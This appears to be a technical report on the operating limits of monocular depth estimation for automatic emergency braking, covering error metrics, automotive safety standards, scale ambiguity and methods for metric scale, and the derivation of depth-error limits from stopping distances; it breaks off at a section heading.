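# Specifying and Assessing the Operating Limits of Monocular Depth Estimation

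## Monocular depth estimation and the vocabulary of safety standards

Monocular depth estimation is the prediction of distance from a single camera image. A monocular depth estimator is a neural network that turns one colour image into a depth map, an array with one distance for each pixel. Robots, driver-assistance systems, augmented-reality headsets and photo-editing software all use depth maps. Older methods of measuring distance need a second camera or a dedicated sensor such as a lidar, which times the return of a laser pulse, and either one adds cost.

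A monocular depth estimator infers distance from perspective, shading, occlusion and other visual cues, whereas a lidar measures it. The network learns what these cues usually mean from its training images, so its estimates can be badly wrong when the camera, road or weather differs from those in the images. Anyone who lets a vehicle brake based on these estimates therefore needs a statement of operating limits that gives the conditions in which the estimates are accurate enough and the evidence for that. Such a statement draws on the vocabularies of computer vision and of the safety standards for road vehicles.

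### Input, output and training

*Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the value at a pixel as the distance from the camera to the scene along that pixel's viewing ray. The camera intrinsics, which are the focal length and other internal parameters, determine each pixel's ray. Other authors measure depth along the camera's optical axis, the line straight out of the lens. The two distances are equal at the centre of the image, but thirty degrees off the axis the distance along the ray is about 15 per cent longer, so a limit in metres has to state which one it uses.

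Metric depth is depth in metres. Relative depth is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an offset. If $D$ is a valid relative depth map, then so is $\alpha D + \beta$ for any positive $\alpha$, with $\beta$ either zero or free. Suppose a relative map gives a pedestrian the value 1 and a truck the value 3. If only the scale is unknown, the truck is three times as far away as the pedestrian, but they could be at 5 and 15 metres or at 20 and 60. If the offset is also unknown, they could be at 15 and 25 metres, and only their order is known. Relative depth is enough for a photo editor to blur the background, but a braking function needs metric depth, which is harder to predict because a small scene nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image.

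Training comes in two forms. In supervised training, engineers give the network images with measured depth, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, such as the mean absolute difference between prediction and measurement. Liu and colleagues note that simple losses of this kind tend to blur the depth edge between an object and its background. The measurements come from depth cameras indoors, lidar on the road, or reconstructions from many photographs, and they have gaps. In KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, the lidar supplies a depth for only about 5 per cent of an image's pixels. Lidar labels in general are noisiest on distant or moving objects, and the vehicle ahead, which matters most to a braking function, is often both distant and moving.

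Self-supervised training needs no measured depth. The network predicts depth for one of two overlapping views, which come from a stereo pair or successive video frames. The training program uses that depth and the cameras' relative position to reconstruct the second view, and the difference between the reconstruction and the real second view is the loss.

### From one dataset to large mixtures

The first learned estimators combined hand-designed image features with a statistical model. In 2014 Eigen and colleagues showed that convolutional networks could produce a whole depth map directly, using one network for the coarse layout and a second to refine the detail. They trained on KITTI and on NYU Depth v2, a set of indoor scenes recorded with a Kinect depth camera. Deeper networks followed, and then vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image more easily. Ranftl and colleagues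 used one to cut relative error by up to 28 per cent compared with convolutional baselines. But models trained on NYU's indoor scenes failed on KITTI's street scenes, and vice versa. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in scene scale and camera intrinsics, and add that the most accurate models had often learned quirks of the single dataset they were trained on, such as its limited depth range.

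Researchers then began to train on many datasets at once, with losses designed to handle the mixture. Recent models learn from tens of millions of images, including computer-generated scenes and photographs labelled by an earlier model. Their developers report zero-shot tests, which are tests on a dataset that the model was not trained on. That dataset may still closely resemble the training data. Liu and colleagues list half a dozen lidar-equipped driving datasets. If a model is trained on five of them and tested on the sixth, the test is zero-shot, even though the roads, weather and cameras may be similar. For a statement of operating limits, it is more useful to know how the test data differed from the training data.

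### Two error measures

Most depth papers report AbsRel and δ1. Write $d_i$ for the measured depth at pixel $i$, $\hat d_i$ for the predicted depth, and $n$ for the number of pixels that have a measurement. AbsRel is the mean of the absolute depth error divided by the true depth:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat d_i - d_i|}{d_i}$$

δ1 is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, that is, the share for which

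$$\max\left(\frac{\hat d_i}{d_i},\ \frac{d_i}{\hat d_i}\right) < 1.25$$

A low AbsRel is good, and so is a high δ1. Here is an image of four pixels:

| Pixel shows | Measured | Predicted | Relative error | Larger ratio | Within 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 5 m | 5.5 m | 0.10 | 1.10 | yes |
| Kerb | 10 m | 9 m | 0.10 | 1.11 | yes |
| Stopped car | 20 m | 26 m | 0.30 | 1.30 | no |
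| Building | 40 m | 34 m | 0.15 | 1.18 | yes |

The relative errors add up to 0.65, so AbsRel is 0.65 / 4, or about 0.16. Three of the four pixels pass the ratio test, so δ1 is 0.75.

If the prediction for the stopped car were 14 metres instead of 26, the relative error would still be 0.30 and the pixel would still fail the ratio test, so both scores would be the same. Neither measure records the direction of an error, which matters on the road because overestimating the 20-metre distance makes a vehicle brake late, while underestimating it makes the vehicle brake early.

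Neither gives the car more weight than the kerb. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) raises the same point about training. Safety engineers usually treat risk as the frequency of a situation (exposure) multiplied by how bad its outcome would be (severity). A standard training loss reflects exposure, since common situations fill the data, but it reflects severity only if someone adds it. An average over pixels also leaves out severity. In a real image, the road, the buildings and the verge can supply most of the measured pixels, so an estimator can score well while misplacing the object that the vehicle is about to hit.

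The scores also depend on whether the testers rescaled the predictions first. If the estimator had halved every distance and predicted 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 metres, AbsRel would be 0.50 and δ1 would be zero. If the testers first double every prediction to fit the measurements, as they must when they test relative depth, AbsRel drops to zero and δ1 rises to 1. An AbsRel figure without a note on rescaling is therefore no evidence of accuracy in metres.

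### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. When scooters appeared in city traffic, many detection datasets contained no scooter riders, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label a rider a pedestrian. This shift involved no change to the vehicle. It also affects a depth estimator, because the training images never paired a scooter rider's shape, posture and height above the road with a distance.

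An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, in which a system is designed to work. The commonly used definition comes from SAE, the engineering society that also defined the levels of driving automation, and it includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD, which is described in words, from the pixels the network receives. This distinction matters because the pixels can change while every stated condition still holds. For example, as a camera sensor ages, its images of the same dry motorway at noon change. A depth estimator can then receive images unlike its training data while the vehicle remains within its ODD. An ODD such as "motorways, daylight, no heavy rain" therefore only partly specifies a depth estimator's operating limit, which must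 also cover the camera.

The coarseness cannot be removed completely. A description of one intersection could include the illumination, colour and texture of everything in it, and at the pixel level the combinations are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that the ODD should guide data collection, and that recordings from varied real conditions should supply the detail that a written description cannot.

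### Which standard covers what

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different aspects of safety. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026), a review of camera, lidar and radar faults, explains the standard's terms. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, such as a cracked lens or a calibration that has drifted. It may appear as an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. An error may lead to a failure, which is the end of the intended behaviour. ISO excludes "nominal performance", or how well the system performs without faults, from the scope of ISO 26262.

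ISO 21448 addresses hazards that can arise when nothing in a system is broken. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification or performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. For example, ISO 21448 applies to a working camera in fog, whereas a broken camera falls under ISO 26262.

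ISO grants that functional insufficiencies, such as an estimator's misreading of fog, could count as systematic faults, and ISO 26262 already covers design faults. They have a separate standard because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and its methods search for deviations from that function. An estimator that mistakes a fog bank for open road computes exactly what its parameters prescribe, so there is no deviation for those methods to find.

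The third document, ISO/PAS 8800 (a "publicly available specification"), addresses the risk of undesired behaviour at vehicle level from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, with machine learning as the main concern (ISO, 2024). *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specification counts as an AI model any construct that makes inferences from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A trained depth estimator meets this definition. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a pre-processing step without AI stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. In a depth pipeline, the routine that corrects lens distortion would be such a step.

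| What is wrong | Example in a braking function that uses estimated depth | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A part is broken or out of adjustment | Dead pixels, cracked lens, drifted calibration | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional code contains a mistake | Wrong lens-distortion correction | ISO 26262 |
| Every part works, but not well enough for the situation | Fog, glare, low sun | ISO 21448 |
| The learned model has a weakness | Too few wet roads among the training images | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |
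| The driver relies on the function beyond its limits | Inattention because the braking "always works" | ISO 21448, in part ISO 26262 |
| Someone attacks the vehicle's electronics | Manipulated camera signal | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Research papers separate these categories less strictly than the standards do. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both broken parts and bad weather, and note that the second use departs from the strict ISO sense. Abrecht and colleagues treat a pattern designed to fool a sign detector as a SOTIF matter, although ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. Readers may therefore need to check which kind of fault the developers of a "fault-tolerant" depth estimator tested.

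The most useful idea in ISO/PAS 8800 for specifying operating limits is the input space, the range of inputs over which the AI component has to meet its requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the AI system's safety requirements partly from its input space definition, and the specification has a subclause on refining that definition. Suppose an estimator stays within its error limit on dry roads by day but exceeds it at night. With a clearly defined input space, developers can tell whoever designs the vehicle function which requirement is affected and in which parts of the space the estimator does and does not meet it, rather than reporting the mediocre average that a vague definition would produce. A list of these partly met requirements provides most of the content for a statement of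 operating limits.

All three documents are under revision, so a specification should cite them by year:

- **ISO 26262:** the current edition dates from 2018. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of Part 10, the guideline part, and on the same day ISO did so for Part 5, on hardware.
- **ISO 21448:** the first edition, of June 2022, still stands. ISO lists it as due for revision, and study of a working draft by ISO began on 3 July 2026.
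- **ISO/PAS 8800:** the first edition appeared in December 2024, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Its successor is to be a full International Standard in several parts. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered ISO's Part 1, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's Part 2, on general requirements.

The vocabulary may change between editions. The registered scope of the new 8800 series uses the term "AI errors" where the 2024 text lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A planned companion, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, has been in preparation since June 2026.

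### Low sun on a wet road

In this example, a car's automatic emergency braking relies on a depth estimator for the distance to the vehicle ahead. The camera is working correctly, rain has just stopped, the sun is low over the road, and a car is stationary 40 metres ahead.

The low sun on the wet surface is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Possenti and colleagues classify low sun angles and glare as triggering conditions. Such a condition leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a functional insufficiency; here, suppose the network learned mostly from dry roads under a high sun. Glare washes out the edge between the stopped car and the bright road behind it, and the network assigns the car the depth of that road, 55 metres. Abrecht and colleagues, following ISO 21448, call such a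 wrong result an output insufficiency. The braking function acts on the 55 metres and brakes too late, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm, an injury to someone, follows only if nothing intervenes. An attentive driver who brakes in time prevents it, and a radar that measures the true distance may also prevent it.

The chain can break at other points too. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, so the vehicle behaves correctly even though the output is wrong. An estimator that misplaces a building by 30 per cent may likewise never affect braking. A depth error alone therefore does not establish a hazard, and a limit on depth error has to come from an analysis of the vehicle function.

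Abrecht and colleagues argue against the simpler approach of skipping the middle of the chain and correcting the wrong distance directly, because quite different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies. The reading of 55 metres could also come from an unusually small car that the network takes for an ordinary one farther away. More training images of wet roads at sunset would help if those conditions caused the error, but not if the car's size did.

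### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour.

A dry motorway under an overcast sky, where tests have found only small depth errors, is a known scenario that is not hazardous. Low sun on a wet road is unknown and hazardous until a test exposes the late braking, after which it is known and hazardous. The developers can then modify the system, restrict the function so that it does not operate in those conditions, or hand control back to the driver. An odd roadside sculpture that no developer thought of, but that the estimator handles well enough, is an unknown scenario that is not hazardous.

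Testing a scenario changes only what developers know about it, so the label "known and not hazardous" is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Engineers can evaluate known hazardous scenarios with targeted tests, because they can recreate conditions such as low sun as often as they like. For unknown hazardous scenarios, ISO 21448 requires validation that their risk is acceptably low, followed by monitoring in the field, because traffic and roads keep changing after release.

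Residual risk is the risk that remains after developers have applied their safety measures. Nolte and colleagues hold that it never reaches zero in an open world, since no one can foresee every situation. Someone must therefore decide how much is tolerable. The acceptance criterion defines what counts as no unreasonable risk for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum rate of collisions per million kilometres. A performance target is a measurable limit on one component, derived from the acceptance criterion. For a depth estimator, it might be the largest tolerable overestimate of the distance to a stopped car.

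The step from the first to the second is the weak point. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes finished safety analyses and system-level requirements, so it treats this step as already done. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the stronger objection that no breakdown into component requirements is available for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in limited conditions and call on the driver when needed. The developers of a depth estimator can therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 and still not know how much depth error the vehicle can tolerate.

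A run-time monitor is a function that checks during operation whether the vehicle can still rely on the estimator, for instance by flagging images unlike any in the training data. It offers some protection in unforeseen scenarios if it detects them. An independent unit is a piece of test data that counts as one separate trial, usually a recorded sequence rather than a single frame. A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 images of the same low sun, wet road and stopped car, so an estimator that gets all 1,800 right has passed only one trial.

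## Geometry: what a single image cannot tell about distance

In the low-sun example, glare caused the wrong distance estimate. But even a perfectly sharp image does not determine distance, because of how a camera projects the world onto its sensor. To give distances in metres, an estimator needs at least one further measurement or assumption, and a statement of operating limits has to include it.

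### Size, distance and focal length

The pinhole model treats the lens as a single point through which all light passes in straight lines. By similar triangles, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ along the optical axis has an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length and both $f$ and $h$ are in pixels. Software can count $h$ in the image, and calibration supplies $f$. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, $H$ and $Z$.

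With a focal length of $f$ = 1,000 pixels, a figure 34 pixels tall could be a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres or a 1.2-metre child at about 35 metres. An estimator that treats the child as an adult overestimates the distance by about 15 metres.

The same holds for a whole scene. A point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ appears in the image at $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$. Multiplying every $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same factor $k$ leaves the image unchanged, because $k$ cancels. A street therefore looks identical to an exact one-tenth-scale model seen from one-tenth of the distance. Perspective, occlusion and relative size are the same in both images, so none of them reveals the scale.

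An unknown focal length adds a second ambiguity. If $f$ and every $Z$ double while $X$ and $Y$ stay the same, the image doesn't change. For example, an adult at 50 metres with $f$ = 1,000 looks like an adult at 100 metres with $f$ = 2,000. Calibration resolves this ambiguity because $f$ is a property of the camera. The first ambiguity remains, since the adult and the child both fit the image even when $f$ is known exactly.

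A real lens is wider than a point, so its defocus blur can indicate scale at short range. *DfD-GS* (2026) uses this blur as a physical cue to scale. The blur depends on the width of the lens opening, which does not grow with the scene. On the road the blur is too faint to use. With the lens focused at infinity, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an opening of 4 millimetres, the blur at 20 metres is 1,000 × 0.004 / 20, or 0.2 pixels.

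### The road-plane cue

A camera on a vehicle comes with one length that does not depend on the scene: its height $c$ above the road. Suppose that the road is flat and the optical axis runs parallel to it. Every point on the road then lies $c$ below the axis, and the pinhole relation puts it $y = fc/Z$ pixels below the horizon. Solved for distance, this is

$$Z = \frac{fc}{y}$$

With $c$ = 1.5 metres, a car whose tyres meet the road 30 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away. The cue also separates the adult from the child, whose feet at 35 metres would be 43 pixels below the horizon.

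The calculation requires the position of the horizon in the image, and that changes with the camera's pitch. Half a degree of pitch moves the image by 1,000 × tan 0.5°, or about 8.7 pixels. If the software still uses the old horizon, it gets 38.7 or 21.3 pixels instead of 30, and the distance comes out at about 39 or 70 metres. The error grows quickly with distance:

| True distance | Pixels below horizon | Result if the camera points 0.5° too high | Result if it points 0.5° too low |
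|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 | 9.5 m | 10.6 m |
| 25 m | 60 | 21.8 m | 29.3 m |
| 50 m | 30 | 38.7 m | 70.5 m |
| 100 m | 15 | 63.2 m | 239.1 m |

The overestimates arise when the vehicle's nose dips, as it does under braking. In *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, Reddy and Liu (2026) put the pitch during hard braking at up to 5 degrees. A 5-degree pitch would shift the image by 87 pixels and place the tyres of the car 50 metres away above the assumed horizon, where the formula gives no distance.

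A slope has the same effect. If the road ahead rises by only 0.9 metres per 100 metres relative to the road under the vehicle, the car at 50 metres again appears to be at 70. To handle steep and graded roads, *The Earth ain't Flat* (2018) estimates a separate patch of ground beneath each vehicle. Errors in camera height matter less because they change the estimated distance only in proportion. If a heavy load lowers a 1.5-metre camera by 5 centimetres, the estimated distances are about 3 per cent too long.

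The specification should therefore state the camera's mounting height and pitch with their tolerances, the loads and suspension movements that those tolerances cover, and whether the software re-estimates the horizon in each frame. A learned estimator needs the same entries to the extent that it relies on the road plane, and only experiments can establish how much it does.

### Scale error and structure error

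The scale factor $s^*$ is the single number by which a predicted depth map must be multiplied to fit the measured depth best. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, divide the measured depth by the predicted depth at every pixel that has a measurement and take the median:

$$s^* = \operatorname{median}_i\left(\frac{d_i}{\hat d_i}\right)$$

A value above 1 means the model underestimated distance. The scale error is how far $s^*$ is from 1, and the structure error is whatever error remains after multiplying the predictions by $s^*$. An estimator that halves every distance has an $s^*$ of 2 and no structure error. In the four-pixel example of the previous section, the ratios are 0.91, 1.11, 0.77 and 1.18, so $s^*$ is 1.01. The scale was almost exactly right, and the misplaced car was a structure error.

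The two errors need different remedies. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a photographed blank wall that may be 1 metre or 5 metres away. A model can recover the wall's flatness and orientation without determining its distance. In that case one known length is enough to correct the whole depth map, but no single length can correct an error in structure.

For a model with perfect structure, δ1 is 1 if $s^*$ lies between 0.8 and 1.25, and 0 otherwise. If $s^*$ is 0.81, the model places a car that is 50 metres away at 62 metres, but δ1 is still 1. A limit for a braking function should therefore state the permitted range of $s^*$, with a tighter bound on overestimates of distance.

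It should also state how the testers computed $s^*$. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on one image in which a model had placed 0.1 per cent of the pixels at 1,000 metres. The median gave 0.80, the ratio of the two maps' median depths gave 0.48, and a weighted fit from another evaluation program gave 0.0034. For a set of images, they report the mean of $\ln(1/s^*)$ as the bias and the standard deviation of $\ln s^*$ as the dispersion. A single constant can correct the model if $s^*$ is 0.7 in every image, but not if it varies between 0.7 and 1.4 from image to image.

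A single factor also works only if the scale error is the same across the whole image. *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!* (2026) describes a tourist photograph from which MoGe-2 reconstructed the arch as 18.8 metres wide instead of 44.8. The model tends to shrink distant structures and pull them towards the camera. A factor of 2.4 would correct the arch but could ruin the foreground. In *FoundationGeo*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that AbsRel kept falling as they fitted the scale to smaller and smaller patches of the image.

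### How current models obtain metric scale

Current metric models differ mainly in where the focal length enters the computation.

Metric3D-v2 converts depths to those of a standard, or canonical, camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. During training, it multiplies each measured depth by 1,000/$f$, so the network learns the depths that would produce the same image in the canonical camera. In use, it multiplies the network's output by $f$/1,000. For the adult at 100 metres with $f$ = 2,000, the network receives only the image, with its 34-pixel figure, and should output 50 metres, which the conversion doubles to 100. Depth Pro uses a similar conversion and can estimate the focal length from the image when calibration does not supply it. DepthVLM instead resizes the input image so that its focal length becomes 1,000 pixels.

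In the models that convert the output, a 10 per cent error in $f$ causes a 10 per cent error in every distance. Resizing an image without updating $f$ can introduce such an error. Reddy and Liu's lens has a focal length of 3,967 pixels in an image 2,880 pixels wide, but 1,763 pixels when the image is reduced to a width of 1,280. If Metric3D-v2 received the smaller image with the old value, its distances would more than double.

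In UniDepthV2 and UniK3D, the software computes viewing rays from the intrinsics, and the network uses them with the image to predict a distance along each ray. If the intrinsics are missing, another part of the network estimates the rays. The effect of a wrong focal length depends on what the network learned from the rays in training, so it is not fixed.

MoGe-2 and three related models apply the camera geometry after the prediction. The network outputs a point map, with coordinates $(x, y, z)$ for every pixel, which is correct only up to a common scale and a shift $t$ along the optical axis. Each point must project onto its own pixel $(u, v)$, so

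$$(u, v) = \frac{f\,(x, y)}{z + t}$$

A solver finds the $f$ and $t$ that fit best over a grid of 64 by 64 points, or only $t$ if calibration supplies $f$. This step cannot determine the scale in metres, because multiplying $x$, $y$ and $z + t$ by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. In MoGe-2, a separate scale head sets the scale by predicting one multiplier from a summary of the whole image, without receiving the focal length. The related model FoundationGeo predicts a multiplier for each pixel instead. *Co-located Mobile AR from Brief Mutual Sightings of Users* (2026) calls the absolute scale of such models "a learned prior", meaning an expectation formed from the training data.

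| Approach | What the focal length does | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical camera | Multiplies the output or sets the size of the input image | The focal length is right, and objects have the sizes usual in training |
| Rays as input | Informs the network's prediction | Training covered similar lenses and scenes |
| Solve after prediction | Affects the shift, but not the predicted multiplier | The look of the scene reveals its size |

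All three approaches depend on a learned prior for scale, even with exact intrinsics. Adding text does not remove this dependence. *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration* (2026) uses scene descriptions to narrow the plausible range of scales, but these convey typical sizes rather than measured ones.

The range of lenses in the training data also matters. FoundationGeo reports lower accuracy on four test datasets with focal lengths between about 1,000 and 1,373 pixels, a range that its training data covered thinly. These datasets also differ from the others in their scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lens. Still, the result is reason enough to list the focal lengths seen in training beside that of the vehicle's camera.

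### Licence-plate lettering as a known length

An object of standard size provides a known length, which can replace the learned prior. Reddy and Liu propose using the lettering on United States licence plates. Their software finds the plate, removes the perspective distortion, measures the height of each character and averages the results. It then solves the pinhole relation for distance, $D = fH/h$. The character height varies by state, from 63 millimetres in Texas and Tennessee to 72 in Michigan, so the software also has to identify the state. Using the Michigan height for a Texas plate would make the estimated distance 14 per cent too long. When something hides the plate, the software switches to a relative-depth network and sets its scale from the last good readings.

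This method is attractive for a safety argument because every source of error can be identified and quantified. Reddy and Liu allow 1.5 per cent for the focal length, 2.3 per cent for manufacturing tolerance and 2.6 per cent for measuring the characters at 10 metres, which combine to 3.8 per cent. The 2.6 per cent is optimistic because it uses the focal length at full resolution. At the reduced resolution of their main evaluation, the characters are less than half as tall in pixels, so the same two-pixel measuring noise would be about 6 per cent.

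In their ranging test, the mean error was 2.3 per cent at 10 metres and 2.8 per cent at 20, well below that estimate. The test used parked vehicles on level ground, with ten plates photographed ten times each at each of five distances from 3 to 20 metres. The resulting 500 frames cover at most 50 different set-ups. The abstract links the 2.3 per cent figure to "3,263 frames", but those frames were used to test plate detection and state identification. In a separate 60-second drive, the combined system had an error of 2.8 per cent at 10 metres.

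The results on pitch do not fit the method's formula. According to the formula, 3 degrees of pitch should increase the distance by 0.14 per cent, but Reddy and Liu measured an error of 9.8 per cent. They report that their correction cut this error to 1.9 per cent. The correction multiplies the distance by the cosine of the pitch angle. At 10 metres, this changes the result by about 1.5 centimetres, so it cannot remove an error of almost a metre. Elsewhere they attribute the 9.8 per cent to methods based on plate width. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that the method is robust to pitch has no support.

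The method also works only at short range. With $f$ = 1,000 pixels, the lettering on a Michigan plate is 1.4 pixels tall at 50 metres. The method needs a visible, legible plate, so it cannot measure the distance to pedestrians, cyclists or fallen cargo. With the depth network active, the system processed about one frame per second on a laptop, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between frames. Reddy and Liu leave a broad outdoor evaluation to future work. For now, the method could serve as an occasional check on an estimator's scale in slow, close traffic.

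### Other sources of scale

Lane and vehicle widths can also serve as known lengths, but they are less exact. Reddy and Liu note that lane-based methods assume a width of 3.7 metres and fail where markings are faded or missing, and that car widths vary by more than 400 millimetres. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that variation amounts to a distance error of over 20 per cent.

A known camera height can correct the scale of a whole depth map. *MonoPP* (2024) describes fitting a plane to the road in the predicted depth map, calculating the camera's height above that plane, and comparing it with the true height. If the calculated height is 1.0 metre and the true height is 1.5 metres, every distance in the map must be multiplied by 1.5. The fit can go wrong when other flat areas dominate the image. *Ground Plane based Absolute Scale Estimation for Monocular Visual Odometry* (Zhou, Dai and Li, 2019)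 also used a ground plane and a known camera height to reduce scale drift when reconstructing a camera's path from its video.

A moving vehicle can use its speed to recover scale. Successive frames determine the camera's movement and the static scene up to a common scale, and wheel sensors fix that scale by measuring the distance travelled. At 20 metres per second, for example, the vehicle moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second. This method fails when the vehicle stops. It also fails for a car ahead that moves at the same speed, because that car's image does not change. An inertial sensor measures acceleration instead, and *Scalix* (2026) points out that scale then becomes unobservable at constant velocity, which is normal in motorway driving.

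It matters whether a source of scale is available while driving or only during training. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) lists speed and inertial data among the cues that developers use during training. In *Camera Height Doesn't Change*, Kinoshita and Nishino (2023) train a network on driving videos by estimating the camera's height from the sizes of passing cars and requiring it to stay constant through each video. A network trained in either way learns to output metres, but in use it sees only a single image, so its scale is still a prior. A specification that lists "vehicle speed" as the source of scale therefore has to state whether the estimator receives the speed while driving.

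The most direct correction uses measured depth at a few pixels. *Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* (2026) uses such points to fit a scale and an offset that vary across the image, so it can also correct errors that differ between foreground and background. *MetricAnything* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to complete a depth map from 2,000 to 40,000 measured pixels, about 1 per cent of the image. In a vehicle, these points would have to come from a lidar, radar or similar sensor, and the estimator would then also be subject to that sensor's operating limits.

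### What training cannot remove

A fixed estimator always returns the same estimate for the same image. If two scenes at different distances produce the same image, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them, however large the network and its training set. For the 34-pixel figure, the best compromise is about 42 metres, which is 19 per cent too far if the figure is the child and 16 per cent too near if it is the adult.

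Training can only change which of the scenes consistent with an image the estimator predicts. After fine-tuning on photographs of landmarks, a version of MoGe-2 estimated the width of the Arc de Triomphe at 43.4 metres, which is close to the truth. A half-size replica of the arch and its surroundings would produce the same image and therefore the same estimate. Fine-tuning also slightly lowered the model's score on the everyday scenes that Jiang and colleagues used.

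Geometry cannot establish how often the ambiguity matters. On most roads, the cars, lanes and doors have familiar sizes that narrow the scale considerably. Single objects are a more realistic concern. An image may show the height of a child behind a parked car but not where the child's feet meet the road, and a low crest can hide the tyres of a stopped vehicle. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the severe errors of current models in everyday scenes were errors of scale, but their test images do not represent the roads of any particular vehicle. The geometry justifies requiring a second source of distance in such situations, but how often they occur and how large an estimator's error is in them have to be measured.

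## Hazard analysis: deriving limits on depth error

Before testing a depth estimator, engineers need to know how large an error the vehicle can tolerate. To find this limit, they start from an accident and work back to the distance the estimator would have had to report to prevent it. They also have to identify the conditions in which the estimator is likely to get that distance wrong.

### From stopping distance to depth error

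A car travels at $v$ = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its automatic emergency braking relies on a depth estimator for the distance. The brakes take effect after a delay of $\tau$ = 0.5 s and then slow the car by $a$ = 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop, the car needs

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 \text{ m}$$

A function with no margin triggers braking when the estimated distance falls to 38.6 metres. If the estimator overstates distance by a factor of 1.25, the threshold for a correct estimate under δ1, the true distance at that moment is 38.6 / 1.25, or 30.9 metres. The car covers 10 metres during the delay, has 20.9 metres left for braking, and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 7 × 20.9), or about 10 m/s.

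With a margin of 5 metres, the function brakes when the estimated distance is 43.6 metres. The car can stop in time if the overstatement is no more than about 13 per cent (43.6 / 38.6 = 1.13). The half-second delay must include the wait for the next image. If engineers left that wait out, a car with ten estimates per second could travel another 2 metres before the function reacted, and the limit would fall to 7 per cent.

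If an estimator reports 0.8 times the true distance, the function without a margin brakes 48 metres from the obstacle, almost 10 metres earlier than necessary. The braking is needless if the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

The tolerable overstatement depends strongly on speed:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed at a factor of 1.25, no margin | Overstatement that a 5 m margin tolerates | Margin needed for a factor of 1.25 |
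|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.1 m | 5.8 m/s | 41% | 3.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 38.6 m | 10.4 m/s | 13% | 9.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 79.3 m | 14.9 m/s | 6% | 19.8 m |

The limit also applies to a particular band of distances. At 20 m/s, the estimate has to fall to 43.6 metres before the true distance falls below 38.6 metres. Estimating that a car is 100 metres away when it is 80 metres away does no harm if the estimates improve in time. *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks* (2022) describes a test in which a pedestrian stood 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres from a parked car for about five seconds each. The monocular distance estimates became less precise as the distance grew, and their noise caused problems in the braking tests. A test with one pedestrian at five positions is too little evidence for setting a limit, but its results are a reason to report errors separately for each distance band.

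The braking function matters as much as the estimator. *The missing link* (2021) assumes a vehicle that detects a stopped car early enough to brake comfortably and stop 4 metres short of it. If comfortable braking means 3 m/s², the car in the example starts braking at 80.7 metres. If the estimator overstates every distance by a factor of 1.25, the car starts braking at 64.5 metres. It can still stop 4 metres short by braking at 4 m/s², although passengers will notice the firmer braking. Emergency braking lacks this reserve of braking force because it is meant to act only when the driver has failed to.

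On a wet road, the tyres may allow a deceleration of only 5 m/s². The car then needs 50 metres to stop, so if the function triggers braking at 43.6 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s even with perfect depth estimates. In the earlier example of low sun on a wet road, the water both contributes to the depth error and lengthens the stopping distance.

### Needless braking as a hazard

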